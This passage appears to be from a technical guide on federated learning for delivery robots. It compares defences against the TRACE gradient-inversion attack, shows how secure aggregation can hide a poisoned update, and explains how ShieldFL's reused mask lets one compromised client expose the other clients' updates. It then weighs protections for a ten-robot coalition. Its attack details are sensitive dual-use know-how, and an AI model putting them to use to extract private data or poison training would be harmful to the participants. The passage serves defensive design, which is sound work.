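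Bhujel and colleagues tested more defences against TRACE, their trained attack on a robot's sequence of gradients. Random guessing among the five possible actions would be right 20% of the time.

| Defence | Actions recovered, PPO | Actions recovered, A2C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Pruning all but the largest 10% of entries | 99.9% | 89.0% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 37.9% | 50.2% |
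| 2-bit quantisation | 19.4% | 41.4% |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.01 | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 59.9% | 64.1% |
| Differentially private training, ε = 10 | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Differentially private training, ε = 1 | 17.6% | 24.5% |

Pruning also barely protected the images, whose reconstructions stayed at 18.8 dB for PPO. This is unsurprising because the tenth of the gradient left after pruning still contains about 94,000 numbers, more than four times as many as the image. Sending only the sign of each number, a compression method listed in *A Survey on Gradient Inversion*, could also leave the action exposed, because the last-layer rule can often recover it from the signs alone when a gradient covers a single step.

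Differentially private training did best, but Bhujel and colleagues tested every defence against a version of TRACE trained only on clean gradients, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears. Changing ε from 10 to 1 made little difference, which suggests that the attack had already failed on the unfamiliar input at the weakest setting. Retraining had greatly improved the attack on averaged gradients, so it might also improve the attack on differentially private training.

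An attacker can also adapt to noise without retraining. In the standard network, the last-layer rule adds up 512 weight gradients for each action. If these are of similar size, their sum is 512 times as large as one gradient, but the sum of 512 independent noise terms is typically only about 23 times as large as one term. The rule might therefore recover more actions than TRACE did at the highest noise level.

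Bhujel and colleagues reported values of ε but did not measure how well the robots navigated with these defences. He and Anle measured how much performance the policy lost, without reporting an ε. A coalition would have to measure both on its own task, using an attacker trained on protected updates.

### Hiding updates from the filters that inspect them

Secure aggregation also hides bad updates. Suppose robot C in the masking example is dishonest and submits −40 instead of −7. Its masked number changes from 20 to 87, which looks as random as before. The coordinator can compute the sum, −38, but can't identify the robot responsible, and the median of the masked numbers would be meaningless.

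Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, describe a conflict between privacy protection, which is meant to make updates indistinguishable, and filtering, which depends on telling them apart. Blockchain schemes record updates where participants can check them, which makes it hard to keep those updates private.

A partial solution is to add up updates within small groups and compare the groups. If ten delivery robots form five groups of two, the coordinator can take the median of the five averages. An intruder who completely blocks the short route for one robot in each of three groups reduces those averages, and therefore the median, from 0.9 to 0.45. Grouping is no better than a plain average in this case, since three blocked robots are enough under either, whereas a median over all ten robots would require five.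 Grouping does help if the blocked robots are in the same group. Groups of two also provide limited privacy, because each update is combined with only one other.

Other schemes divide the work between two servers that must not collude. In ShieldFL, each client encrypts its gradient and each server holds part of the decryption key. The servers add a random mask to each gradient before comparing its direction with a baseline. Wu and colleagues found that ShieldFL uses the same mask for every gradient, so one compromised client can be enough to expose the others' updates. If the mask is 50, for example, updates of 4, −2 and −7 become 54, 48 and 43. An attacker who sees these numbers and knows from the compromised client that the first update was 4 can calculate the mask and then the other two updates.

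Using a different mask for each gradient would close this leak but make the comparison harder, because the servers would have to remove the effect of each mask without seeing the gradient. Wu and colleagues also cite leaks in two similar schemes, PEFL and LSFL. They trace the problems to the similarity measure, which compares every update with the same baseline.

Wu and colleagues propose a repaired scheme with new methods for checking the length and direction of encrypted gradients. It requires a key centre to create the keys and distribute shares of them, and two servers that do not collude. If one server actively cheats, the clients' updates stay private, but that server can falsify the result. Proofs of correct computation could prevent this, but Wu and colleagues leave them to future work.

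Even a perfectly private filter can reject honest robots from unusual districts. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) notes more generally that uneven data across clients weaken both robust aggregation and differential privacy.

### Choosing protections for ten robots

The coalition of ten delivery robots has several options, depending on whom its members trust:

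| Concern | Protection | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper or interceptor behind the gateway | Encryption and authentication from each robot to the coordinator; fixed reporting times and message sizes | The interceptor can still drop messages |
| Someone who records traffic to decrypt later | Hybrid key exchange, starting now | Does not protect earlier recordings |
| Outsiders who obtain the shared model | No published intermediate versions; clipping and noise for whole trips if the final policy is public | Probably a worse policy |
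| Curious server | Secure aggregation, with at least eight robots reporting | No median and no separate tests of each robot's policy |
| Dishonest members, but a trusted coordinator | Updates visible to the coordinator; robust aggregation | The coordinator could run gradient inversion |
| Curious server and dishonest members | Two servers run by independent organisations | More parties to trust, and a more complex system |
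| Intruder at the shared gate | Checks of transitions on each robot; comparison of success counts | Counts reveal something about each district |

The first two protections are worth having in any case because they add little overhead and still let the coordinator inspect updates. Secure aggregation needs a minimum of eight reports, so a round can continue if the interceptor blocks both robots behind the gateway.

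After that, the choice depends mainly on who runs the coordinator. If all the firms trust the organisation that runs it, the coalition can keep the updates visible and use a robust rule. If one of the competing firms runs it, the others have good reason to insist on secure aggregation. They would lose the median's protection against complete blocks, but each robot could still check its own transitions before training on them, which is their best way of detecting an intruder.

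The coalition should also ask whether the recorded states need to include delivery addresses. In this example, the choice between street and courtyard depends only on the travel times and the gate. If the robots train without the addresses, nobody can recover them directly from an update, even after breaking the encryption. An attacker might still infer an address from a route or a camera image.
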